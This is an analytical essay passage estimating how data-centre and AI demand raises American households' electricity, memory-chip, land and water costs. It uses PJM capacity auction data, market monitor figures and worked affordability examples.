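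Customers are also paying for data centres that companies may never build, because the auction depends on forecast demand. The monitor and state consumer advocates therefore asked PJM to remove data centres from its forecast before an auction in December 2026 (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from*). The auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in data-centre costs to bills, according to Hall (2026, *Electricity grid watchdog warns of higher prices after delayed PJM market reforms*). PJM's board refused to delay the auction. Its chair argued that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*).

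High prices haven't yet brought much new supply. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW from new power stations and upgrades to existing ones, leaving PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. New Jersey's investigation says investors are reluctant to build because they don't know how many data centres will appear or how PJM will change its rules. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes an earlier shortfall to supply-chain problems and the surge in data centres. In the short run, the higher price therefore mostly transfers money from customers to the owners of existing power stations.

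### Separating data centres from fuel and storms

Capacity is only part of the cost of wholesale power, which suppliers buy and resell to households. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) compares the wholesale cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) for January to July of 2025 and 2026.

| Component | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | +$23.96 |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | +$11.23 |
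| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | +$1.14 |
| Other | $1.71 | $2.34 | +$0.63 |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | +$36.96 |

The monitor estimates that the total for 2026 would have been $106.05 per MWh if data centres had not raised the price of capacity. By this estimate, data centres account for $10.48 per MWh, or 9 per cent of the total. That share excludes any effect they had on the price of energy itself, which accounted for most of the year's increase.

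In the first half of the year, fuel and similar costs explained 35 per cent of the rise in energy prices. Another 45 per cent came from penalties that PJM adds to the price when a power line is overloaded and no power station can relieve it. The default penalty is $2,000 per MWh. The highest-capacity lines affected by these penalties were overloaded mainly during the January storm. The total cost of wholesale power averaged $191 per MWh that month and $85 in March. The monitor thinks PJM often triggers the penalties by lowering the limits on its lines without good reason.

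Data centres may have contributed to some of this. On 26 May, for instance, lines in Virginia's "Data Center Alley" were overloaded for several hours. More demand can also mean running more expensive power stations. So 9 per cent probably underestimates data centres' total effect on PJM's wholesale costs, but attributing the whole increase to them would greatly overestimate it.

### When more demand lowers the price

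Outside PJM, growing demand has often coincided with lower prices. Berkeley Lab and Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity use grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, after adjusting for inflation. A likely reason is that much of a grid's cost is fixed, so more customers can share it.

Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 billion kWh a year, with fuel costing another 4 cents per kWh. Electricity then costs 10 cents per kWh, including 6 cents for fixed costs. If data centres buy another 2 billion kWh a year and the existing grid can serve them, fixed costs fall to 5 cents per kWh and the price falls to 9 cents. If serving them requires another $240 million a year for power lines and power stations, fixed costs rise to 7 cents per kWh and the price rises to 11 cents. If the extra equipment costs $120 million a year, the price stays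 at 10 cents.

Electricity prices in the United States have both fallen and risen as demand has grown. Real prices fell in Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota while these states added large industrial users and data centres, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*. The states had plenty of cheap wind and solar power, and the new customers shared existing costs. The center also finds that prices rose broadly in early 2026, especially in PJM and the Southeast.

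Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also finds that demand growth goes with lower prices nationally, but that planned data centres have already raised prices in PJM and worsened a shortage of grid equipment. It warns that the national pattern may not last, because the proposed growth is much larger and more sudden than past growth. The literature review *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* argues that future prices will depend heavily on rules that stop large users from shifting their costs to households. It also warns that, without coordination, costs could rise because companies can build data centres faster than power stations and transmission lines.

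In 2024, auditors for Virginia's legislature found that the state's electricity rates divided existing costs fairly between data centres and other customers. But they estimated that rapid data centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, not counting inflation, because the state would need so much new generation and transmission.

Data centres use a larger share of electricity in Ireland than in any American region except Virginia. They used 5 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office. Their share roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020, while household prices stayed close to 25 euro cents per kWh. Prices rose sharply only from 2021, when gas became expensive across Europe. This suggests that data centres can grow quickly without making electricity much more expensive, although Irish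 prices were already among Europe's highest and might have fallen without the data centres. The grid around Dublin eventually ran short of capacity, and its operator stopped accepting most new data centres there.

The difference between these cases seems to depend on spare capacity. Data centres can help pay for power stations and lines that would otherwise sit partly idle. Once a region has to build more or compete for what exists, other customers pay more. Studies of years when demand barely grew therefore provide little evidence about what happens when supply is tight.

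### Memory chips

Memory chips are the clearest case of AI companies outbidding households, because both buy from the same few manufacturers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. They also make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which uses much of the same factory space. According to Micron, high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary DRAM.

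Suppose a manufacturer makes 300 units of ordinary memory, then moves a third of its capacity to high-bandwidth memory. It now makes 200 units of ordinary memory and only about 33 units of high-bandwidth memory. A fairly small increase in memory for AI can therefore take a lot of memory away from other buyers. AI companies also buy ordinary memory for their servers, which adds to the shortage.

Manufacturers favoured AI companies because they paid more and would sign large contracts. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers under its Crucial brand, so that it could supply bigger customers in faster-growing markets. In February 2026 the market research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise by 90 to 95 per cent in a single quarter. Some memory kits for home computers had already more than tripled in price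 within a few months.

Phone and computer prices rose much less, because memory is only one part of each device. Another research firm, Gartner, forecast in February 2026 that memory and storage prices would rise by 130 per cent by the end of the year. It expected this to make computers 17 per cent and phones 13 per cent more expensive than in 2025. It also expected manufacturers to sell about 10 per cent fewer computers and 8 per cent fewer phones.

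Cheap phones are the most exposed to rising memory prices. If a $100 phone contains $20 of memory and the price of memory doubles, the manufacturer has to raise the phone's price by about 20 per cent, accept a lower profit or install less memory. For a $1,000 phone with $60 of memory, the same change adds only 6 per cent to the price.

The rise in memory prices has fewer competing explanations than the rise in electricity prices, which also reflects storm damage and the replacement of old grid equipment. But memory prices have always moved in large cycles, and manufacturers had cut production after a slump in 2023, so supply was already limited when AI demand rose. Some buyers probably also made the shortage worse by stockpiling.

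People can usually respond to higher phone prices by keeping an old phone for another year. A phone isn't needed for bare survival, although many people need one to find work, receive money or use public services. Food and heating are much harder to postpone, so the same competition for either would do much more harm.

### Land and water near data centres

Data centres have raised the price of land in a few places. Developers have paid more than $2 million an acre for sites in Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centres are most concentrated. Average American cropland cost $5,830 an acre in 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture, so these sites cost over 300 times as much. But the sites' value comes from nearby power lines, fibre-optic cables and other data centres, which ordinary farmland lacks.

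Data centres take up little land. If American data centres used 100 gigawatts and needed two acres per megawatt, they would occupy 200,000 acres, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the country's farmland. That is far too little to affect national food prices, although it could make housing more expensive near popular sites. Data centres also allow some counties to tax homeowners less. Virginia's auditors found that they provided up to 31 per cent of local government revenue in counties with an established data centre industry.

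Water use is also small nationally but can be large locally. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling. This is roughly 0.1 per cent of what the country's public water systems supply. The power stations that served the data centres consumed about 12 times as much. Virginia's auditors found that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

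The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, is an extreme case. Google's data centres used 355 million gallons of water there in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The local effect depends on who pays for new supply as well as on how much water a data centre uses, and in The Dalles Google agreed to pay for improvements to the water system. Nobody has found that data centres have made drinking water unaffordable for a whole region, but in a dry area with a small water system, one large site could lead to restrictions or higher bills.

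### What this means for a household

A household's capacity charge in PJM depends on how much power it uses when demand is highest. A household that uses 3 kilowatts at that time pays about $360 a year for capacity at the 2026/27 price. The monitor's estimates attribute 45 per cent of that to data centres, so AI costs the household roughly $162 a year.

This agrees fairly well with actual bills. At the same 3 kilowatts, the jump in the capacity price from 2024/25 to 2025/26 would add $22 a month. New Jersey's utility regulator said bills there rose by $22.67 to $28.02 a month in June 2025, mainly because of that jump, according to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* in The Energy News Beat. Bills elsewhere have changed much less. Maryland's consumer advocate expected one utility's customers to pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27, and another's to pay $3.36 a month less after credits.

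If the household also buys two $300 phones every three years and a $700 computer every five, Gartner's forecast price increases would add about $50 a year. The table compares these added costs with average spending among all American households, about $78,000 a year, and among the poorest fifth, about $34,000. It uses the same electricity and device purchases for both, so it probably overstates the cost to the poorer household.

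| Cost | Per year | Share of average spending | Share of spending in the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity charges due to data centres | $162 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| More expensive phones and computers | $50 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Both | $212 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The $162 estimate counts some data centres that don't run AI and leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices, so it could overstate or understate AI's effect. If AI caused the entire increase in PJM's wholesale costs between 2025 and 2026, which is a deliberately high assumption, a household using 29 kWh a day would pay about $390 more a year for electricity. With the extra cost of devices, the total would be $440, or 1.3 per cent of spending in the poorest fifth of households.

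Businesses also pay higher electricity prices and may pass the cost on to customers. But even if PJM's 67 million residents ended up paying all $6.3 billion of the data-centre costs from the July 2026 auction, that would be $94 per person per year.

These costs could still force a household with no savings to choose between heating and other necessities, but they are far from making life unaffordable for most Americans. If a family spends $34,000 a year and its subsistence bundle costs $25,000, its affordability is 1.36. Adding $440 to the cost of the bundle reduces that to 1.34.

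The same increase can matter more in a poor country. A 13 per cent rise in the price of a $150 phone is about $20, nearly a week's income for someone who lives on $3 a day. That person can go without a new phone, but could not go without food if it became more expensive. None of the price effects measured so far shows AI taking enough land from food production to matter to them.

### From a shortage to a much larger AI economy

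Electricity and memory prices show that AI companies can outbid other customers when supply is slow to respond. Demand can also raise prices before anyone uses the resource. In PJM, customers pay through capacity auctions for data centres that don't yet exist. Capacity costs there more than doubled between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while total electricity use rose by only 1.8 per cent.

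Prices like these are not a reliable basis for estimating the effect of a hundred times as much AI. In the small-region example, the first 5 MW of extra demand doesn't change the price, and the next 5 MW quadruples it. A small effect today could therefore become large with little warning. It could also disappear if companies build enough power stations and memory factories, as they have after many earlier shortages. The data so far cover too short a period to show how supply will respond over decades.

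They also come from a world where most people still earn wages, so they can't show what would happen if AGI lowered wages while raising prices.

The example family's affordability would fall to 1 if electricity rose to 5.7 times its 2026 price, or about $1.03 per kWh, and nothing else changed. That is far above what American households have ever paid on average, but the owner of an H100 chip could pay up to $1.97 per kWh. At that price, the same amount of electricity would cost the family about $20,900 a year and reduce its affordability to 0.77. Households pay much less today because there is still enough electricity for both them and the chips, and because regulators set most of their rates.
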